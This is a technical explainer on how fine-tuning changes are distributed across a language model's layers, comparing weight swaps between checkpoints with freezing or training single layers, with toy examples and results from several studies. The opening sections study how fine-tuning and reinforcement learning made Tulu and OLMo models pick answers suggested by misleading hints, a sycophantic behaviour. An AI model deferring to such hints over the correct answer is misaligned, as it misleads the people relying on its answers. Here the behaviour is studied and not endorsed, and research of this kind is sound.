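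The researchers then asked whether fine-tuning had built this mechanism into the heads. They took three "readers", which attend to the letter of the suggested option, and three "writers", which strongly affect the answer, and copied the base model's query and output weights for these six heads into Tulu SFT. On questions where a related model had followed the hint, Tulu SFT chose the suggested answer 80% of the time with its own weights and 81% to 82% of the time with the copied weights. This swap measures the sum of the own-weight effect and the interaction, and that sum was close to zero. Copying the heads' key and value weights gave the same result.

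Copying the first 12 layers of Tulu SFT into the base model raised the rate at which it chose the suggested answer from 21% to 90%. All six heads are in later layers, so they kept their base weights and only their input changed. The researchers didn't check whether the same heads carried the behavior in this hybrid, but the two swaps together suggest that fine-tuning changed what the heads receive.

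Gupta and colleagues also examined a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, which made misleading hints more effective in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. It raised the hint's effect on the probability of the suggested answer by 4 to 12 percentage points, depending on the test. They ran the checkpoints from before and after this stage on the same prompt and swapped their attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws from earlier ones. In the table, 1 means a checkpoint reached the other's level, and a negative number means it moved away. The first number in each cell is for the later checkpoint with the earlier one's patterns, and the second is for the reverse.

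| Layers with exchanged patterns | Tulu | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers below the readers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Reader layers only | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| Main writer layer only | 0.68, 0.64 | no separate layer |
| Six layers and the writer layer | 0.88, 0.89 | no separate layer |

Swapping only the reader layers' patterns between the Tulu checkpoints made each one behave less like the other. The later checkpoint's patterns made the hint less effective in both models. That checkpoint is still easier to mislead overall, so other changes must outweigh this effect. The result is tentative because the test used only 57 questions. On a similar set, the checkpoints differed by about 6 percentage points, so a value of −0.29 would correspond to less than 2 points.

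The two numbers in each cell are close, which suggests that the patterns have about the same effect in either checkpoint and interact little with the rest of the change. But the effects of different layers overlap. Exchanging only the six layers or only the writer layer gives about 0.7, while exchanging them all together gives less than 0.9. Part of the six layers' effect probably runs through the writer layer, so adding the separate results would count that part twice.

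The researchers discovered the role of the writer layer by accident. They had decided beforehand that the six layers must move the outcome more than twice as far as any control set. Tulu failed this test because some random control sets included the writer layer and moved the outcome by 0.63 to 0.74. The researchers then drew 20 new sets per model that avoided the layers already implicated, and all of these moved the outcome by less than 0.3 in either direction. The second result supports a location in the middle of the network, but the researchers tested the writer layer on the same questions that had led them to notice it.

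Exchanging attention patterns is a form of activation patching, so it cannot separate the effects of a layer's own weight changes from those inherited from earlier layers. Exchanging only the queries moved 46% to 57% of the difference, but queries are also activations, so the same limitation applies. Determining whether reinforcement learning changed the attention weights in the six layers or only their input would require swapping the weights themselves.

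### States exchanged across depth

Laubrock stitched checkpoints together in both directions, so we can put his results into the four-run split. Besides authorship, he studied whether models can tell if a negated statement is true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the model Apertus, fine-tuning removed a modest ability to recognize AI-written textbook summaries but repaired the judgment of negation. A linear probe on the base model's internal states correctly classified every negated statement as true or false, yet the base model's answers tended to rank true statements below false ones.

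The table gives Apertus's sensitivity score for each combination. The tuned model is the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning.

| Judgment and boundary | Base | Only late layers tuned | Only early layers tuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, after layer 8 | 0.43 | 0.59 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Negation, after layer 8 | −0.87 | 4.15 | 1.21 | 4.15 |
| Negation, after layer 12 | −0.87 | 1.33 | 4.15 | 4.15 |

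For authorship, the total effect is −0.47. The pure indirect effect of the first eight layers is −0.93, about twice as large. The pure direct effect of the late layers (+0.16) and the interaction (+0.30) partly offset this damage.

For negation, the interaction is −2.08 at the first boundary and −2.20 at the second, compared with a total effect of 5.02. The measure may cause these interactions, because the highest possible score with 300 pairs of statements is 4.15. Once one half of the model reaches that score, the other half cannot raise it.

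With two boundaries, we can also divide credit for the repair among three blocks of layers. If we install the tuned layers from first to last, layers 1 to 8 get 2.08, layers 9 to 12 get 2.94 and the last 20 layers get nothing. If we install them from last to first, layers 1 to 8 get nothing, layers 9 to 12 get 2.82 and the last 20 get 2.20. Layers 9 to 12 get nearly the same credit in either order, so their new weights are the best-supported source of the repair.

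Laubrock also exchanged states at only some token positions to locate the change within the prompt at a given layer. In OLMo 2, the tuned model's states at the statement transferred 82% of the repair to the base model at layer 12 but none from layer 20 onward. The states after the statement transferred 37% at layer 12 and 97% at layer 16. In Apertus, the statement's states never transferred more than 23%, while the states after it transferred 96% at layer 10. Fine-tuning apparently changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, in a form the base model's later layers could already use. In Apertus, most of the repair first appeared at the positions after the statement.

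Like other patches of the residual stream, these exchanges combine own-weight effects, inherited effects and interactions from all the layers below, so they can't show which computation produced the repair.

Patching only some directions of a state can also be misleading when the directions that are easiest to interpret don't carry the improvement by themselves. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes four months after June, raising its accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. The easiest change to interpret was at layer 18, where training visibly sharpened a set of directions that encode numbers. Copying the tuned model's values along those directions into the base model raised accuracy only to 37.3%, while copying the 16 directions along which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain.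 The result was the same for a model that reached 73.3% after being trained only to sharpen the number directions, with no training on its answers.

### Which results can be compared

The two most closely matched measurements both compare Tulu SFT with its Llama base. Gupta and colleagues found that a hybrid with the first 12 layers tuned needed only the base model's late layers to follow misleading hints. Zhou found a positive interaction of 0.46 logits for the same two checkpoints, which means that the tuned late layers add more when they receive the tuned upstream state. These findings are compatible because they measure different effects. Gupta and colleagues tested how much of the behavior the base late layers can produce from tuned input, which is the pure indirect effect that Zhou doesn't report. Zhou measured how much the tuned late layers add, averaged over ordinary disagreements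 between the models.

The results for Zhou's released instruction-tuned models and Laubrock's Apertus seem to conflict. Both interactions come from the same four combinations, but Zhou's reinforces the effect of fine-tuning and Laubrock's opposes it. Zhou scored tokens chosen because the tuned model preferred them, whereas Laubrock scored how well a fixed pair of answers separated two classes of text, on a scale with a ceiling. Zhou's English-trained Llama models also have negative interactions, so these aren't peculiar to Laubrock's measure. The sign evidently depends on the model and the behavior, and one shouldn't assume it for a fine-tune that nobody has measured.

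Laubrock traces the loss of authorship sensitivity to early weights, while *The Convergence Gap* finds the largest effects in late MLPs. Both used weight swaps, so the difference comes from the outcomes they measured. A late layer can delay the final prediction without affecting how well the model distinguishes two kinds of text.

Other differences come from what the researchers exchanged. Gupta and colleagues found almost no effect from exchanging the weights of six heads, whereas exchanging five whole layers, which contain far more weights, had a large effect in the sycophancy experiment described earlier. Chaudhury's peak in the middle of a Llama model came from patching whole states, so it should be grouped with Laubrock's state exchanges.

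Zhou and Laubrock both studied OLMo 2 7B, so their results could be compared more directly. Zhou found an average interaction of 1.85 logits between the base model and its final instruction-tuned version. Laubrock already computes the log-odds of the two permitted answers for every text before converting them into a sensitivity score. Applying the four-run formula to those log-odds, with the sign set so that higher always means more correct, would put his interactions on nearly the same scale as Zhou's and remove the ceiling.

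## Compare the split with training only some layers

Every hybrid so far combines weights from two finished checkpoints. Developers can also freeze some layers during training and train only the others. Both methods produce a model with base weights in some layers and new weights in the rest. Swapping a layer tests what its learned weights do in a finished model, while freezing it tests what the model would have learned without changing that layer. The other layers may then learn different weights to compensate.

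As before, v(S) is the outcome when only the layers in S have tuned weights. Let r(S) be the outcome when developers start from the base model and train only the layers in S. The two agree when S is empty or contains every layer, but they can differ for any other S.

| | After full training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Only layer l is new | v({l}): keep layer l, reset the rest | r({l}): train layer l alone |
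| Every layer except l is new | v(N without l): reset layer l | r(N without l): freeze layer l |

### Two small cases

Removing a layer's update after training can undo the new behavior even if training could have produced that behavior without changing the layer. Suppose the brace's margin over "The" is −3 in the base model and the training target is +1. Two layers each add a constant to the margin, starting at 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The two constants have equal effects, so they rise together and stop at 2 each. Removing either one then leaves the margin at −1, but if only one had been trained, it would have risen to 4 and reached the target alone.

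| Layers with new weights | From full training, v | Trained in that combination, r |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −3 |
| One of the two | −1 | +1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

Resetting either layer after training loses the brace, but freezing either one from the start does not, because training then raises the other layer's constant to 4. The interaction is 0 in the v column and −4 in the r column. The layers act independently in the finished model, but either could have learned the whole behavior, and swapping weights between the two checkpoints can't reveal this.

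In an example of the reverse case, a model is trained to output 10 on two kinds of prompt. The stream starts at 0. Layer 1 adds a on the first kind of prompt and nothing on the second. Layer 2 adds max(h + c, 0), where h is its input. In the base model a = 0 and c = −1, so layer 2 adds nothing on either kind, and a small change in c has no effect. Gradient descent therefore changes only a at first. Once a exceeds 1, layer 2 adds to the stream on the first kind of prompt, and c begins to rise. Once c exceeds 0, layer 2 adds to the stream on the second kind too.

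Only c = 10 and a = 0 give the right output on both kinds of input, so training with small steps eventually returns layer 1 to its base value. Resetting layer 1 after training therefore has no effect. But if developers freeze layer 1 from the start, c never changes and the output stays at 0.

### Block swaps and selective training in OLMo2

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* used both interventions. Swapping the first 20% of layers between the base and tuned versions of OLMo2-13B lowered the MMLU score by 0.001, swapping the last 20% lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. The scores are fractions of questions answered correctly, so the largest change is 0.3 percentage points, or about 42 of MMLU's 14,000 questions.

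The researchers divided each model into five segments and trained LoRA adapters in some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. On GSM8K, OLMo2-7B scored 0.375 with adapters in only the second segment and 0.28 with adapters in every layer. The abstract gives the gain as 10.2%, but the rounded scores differ by 9.5 percentage points, or about a third in relative terms. The larger models gained less from training only the best middle segment. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.30, compared with 0.27 with adapters in every layer, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.32, compared with 0.29. With adapters in only the first segment, these two models scored 0.22 and 0.25.

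The two results are compatible for several reasons:

- MMLU mostly tests knowledge from before fine-tuning. If the base and tuned models have similar MMLU scores, there is little difference for any swap to transfer. GSM8K asks for worked solutions, which further training can change more.
- The headline figures come from models of different sizes. The swaps also used released checkpoints, whereas the adapters came from new training runs.
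- The swaps measure a change from an intact model, while the 10.2% compares one way of training with another.

Both results could hold even with the same model, data and benchmark, because a segment trained alone can learn what full training would have spread over many layers, as in the first small case. To test this directly, one could take the model trained with adapters in every layer, keep only the second segment's adapters, and compare that hybrid with the model in which only the second segment was trained.

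The swap effects may also be noise. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) changed the first 14 layers of another model by a relative amount of only 2 × 10⁻⁷, and that model's MMLU score fell by 0.91 percentage points, three times the largest swap effect. Its GSM8K score fell by 1.46 points. By that standard the 9.5-point gain is substantial, but the 3-point gains are less certain. The best combination of segments also differed among the three models, and choosing the best one by its test score exaggerates its advantage. The 32-billion-parameter model unexpectedly scored below the 7-billion one, which suggests that the scores partly reflect something other than mathematical ability, such as answer format.

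The size of the weight changes would also have been a poor guide to which layers to train. The changes were largest in OLMo2-13B's final layers. But when the researchers trained one tenth of the layers at a time, the last tenth gave the lowest score (0.382) on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, and the fifth tenth gave the highest (0.477).

### Experiments that tried both on the same layers

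Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant-Layer ZO*, compared a layer trained alone with the same layer taken from a model in which all layers were trained. They used zeroth-order training, which needs no backward pass. Each step measures the loss with a small random vector added to the weights and again with it subtracted, then uses the difference to decide how far to move along that vector. In LLaMA2-7B, layer 1 (the second of 32, counting from 0) did far better than the others when trained alone.

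| Task | Base | All layers trained | Layer 1 trained alone | Layer 1 kept from full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 58.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 36.5 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 38.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 81.0 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 19.7 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 31.2 |

On WSC, training only layer 1 recovered slightly more than the full gain, but a hybrid of the base model and layer 1's weights from full training recovered only 7% of it. Of the 104 test questions, the base model answered 38 correctly, the fully trained model 66, the model with only layer 1 trained 67, and the hybrid 40. The best hybrid for any single layer answered only 41. On sentiment, the two interventions recovered similar shares of the gain, 96% and 91%.

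Yu and colleagues suggest that resetting the other layers may remove changes that layer 1's update had come to depend on. Alternatively, layer 1 may have learned less because the other layers were learning too, as in the JSON example. Resetting only layer 1 in the fully trained model would help distinguish these explanations. A large loss would show that the rest of the model depends on layer 1's update, while little or no loss would favor the second explanation.

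Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, compared freezing layers during training with resetting them afterwards. They trained four models on English mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy on the English part of MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. Before this training, the average was 78.4%.

| Weights left at their base values | Frozen during training | Reset after training |
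|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| First 6 and last 2 layers | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| First 8 and last 4 layers | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| All attention weights, and the MLPs in the first 6 and last 2 layers | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| Middle layers | 78.2% | 78.9% |

Resetting did at least as well as freezing in every row. Bandarkar and Peng suggest that even updates that are later discarded can help the optimizer find good values for the remaining parameters, as happens in the second small case. The evidence is thin, however. The English test has 250 problems, so a difference of 0.3 points over four models is about three answers in a thousand.

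### How much of the gain one layer recovers

Yu and colleagues also trained each layer of LLaMA2-7B alone with AdamW, a standard gradient method, and the concentration in layer 1 disappeared. On DROP, where full training raised the score from 19.7 to 48.7, each layer recovered 49% to 96% of the gain. On WSC, each layer recovered at least half of the gain.

These percentages measure how much each layer could learn if it were the only one trained. They cannot be shares of the change that full training made, because on DROP the 32 percentages add up to about 23 times the full gain.

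The ranking also depends on the training method. Layer 0 scored 37.5 on WSC with zeroth-order training and 64.4 with gradients. A zeroth-order method can train a layer only if random changes to the layer's weights noticeably affect the loss. Yu and colleagues attribute layer 1's advantage to its sensitivity to such changes and to its early position, which lets later layers carry and amplify the effect. So a large downstream-mediated effect on the loss can make a layer easy to train, regardless of how full training would have changed that layer.

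In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, define a layer's contribution as

[r({l}) − r(∅)] / [r(N) − r(∅)]

The experiments covered seven Qwen models and three training algorithms on mathematics, code and tasks for AI agents. Training only one layer often recovered most of the gain from training all layers, and sometimes exceeded it. The best layers to train were in the middle of the network, and the ranking of layers was similar across tasks, algorithms and both Qwen families.

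Recovery was less complete with evolution strategies, a reward-based method that tries out many randomly altered copies of the model instead of using gradients. Yu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Full training raised accuracy from 29.2% to 58.7%. Training only layer 6 recovered 79% of that gain, compared with 21% for layer 0 and 10% for layer 34.

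A stable ranking of layers could reflect the base model more than the new skill. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a given pretrained model keeps changing the same regions of its weights, and attributes this to a bias from the pretrained model. If the same layers are easiest to train for both mathematics and code, their high scores don't show that either skill is located there.

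Training one layer alone can also be enough even though restricting the other layers in a joint run does harm. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) varied the rank of LoRA adapters, which limits how many independent directions of change they can make. It used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Cutting the rank from 32 to 20 in the layers with the smallest gradients lowered test accuracy, although the reward during training stayed the same. Gradient size barely distinguished the layers, since the top 30% of them carried only 35.7% of the total signal.

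### What a causal claim about training needs

A claim such as "the middle layers are the best place to learn mathematics" is about a training procedure, so the researcher has to vary the procedure and hold the rest constant. She might vary which layers can change, the rank of their adapters or, as in Zhou's English and coded requests, the wording of the training data. *Rethinking Local Learning* includes a closely matched control. The paper's method trains the first half of a model on a separate reconstruction loss, while the control freezes that half and keeps every other setting the same. Under supervised fine-tuning, the method beat the control on all seven benchmarks, by 1.24 points on average.

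Each version should see the same examples in the same format for the same number of steps. Matching the size of the update is harder. In the JSON example, full training moves two constants by 2 each, for a total squared change of 8. Training one layer alone moves its constant by 4, for a squared change of 16. If the researcher limited the squared change to 8, the constant would stop at about 2.83 and the margin at −0.17, so "The" would still score higher. The single layer therefore appears to be enough when the number of steps is matched, but not when the update size is matched. It is best to report both comparisons, because matching steps helps a developer choose how to train, while matching update size tests whether a change of a given size has a larger effect in one layer than in another.

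A learning rate that suits the whole model may also be too low for one layer. Yu and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They also tried larger random changes to layers 0, 15 and 30. The best WSC scores for these layers were 39.5, 45.2 and 53.9, well below layer 1's 64.4.

Each version also needs to be trained with several seeds. Yu and colleagues used a single seed for most of their results but repeated four tasks with three seeds. On sentiment in LLaMA2-7B, full training averaged 92.4 (standard deviation 0.2), and training only layer 1 averaged 90.3 (standard deviation 0.5). Training the single layer was slightly but consistently worse on that task, even though its average over the original nine tasks was higher.

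### Which intervention suits which purpose

An auditor wants to know what a particular finished model contains, so swapping between its checkpoints in both directions is the right tool. Retraining with a layer frozen would create a different model and could not show what is in the original.

To repair a model, an engineer can reset a suspect layer and test the result. If she plans to train the model again, she also needs to know whether freezing that layer would keep the unwanted behavior from returning. In the JSON example, resetting one layer removes the brace, but the brace returns in the next training run even if that layer is frozen.

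Developers can also merge models by combining layers from each after training, and it can help to train every layer first. Bandarkar and Peng combined the middle layers of a model trained on mathematics with the outer layers of one trained on Swahili, Bengali or Telugu. Average accuracy on mathematics problems in those languages rose from 19.0% to 21.5%, but only to 20.4% when they kept the layers they would later discard frozen during training. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that full training also lets developers choose the layers afterwards, whereas freezing requires them to know the right ones in advance or run many trials.

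For efficient tuning, only r(S) matters, so developers have to train the candidates. Measuring existing models can shorten the list. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) chooses layers by how much they change the internal representations. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) uses path patching to decide where to put adapters, then tests the choice by training with a fixed budget. Developers also need to measure the savings. In Yu and colleagues' zeroth-order runs on LLaMA2-7B, training one layer instead of 32 made each step 4.5 times as fast on short prompts but only 1.1 times as fast on long ones, and peak memory fell by less than 1%, because every step still had to run the whole model.
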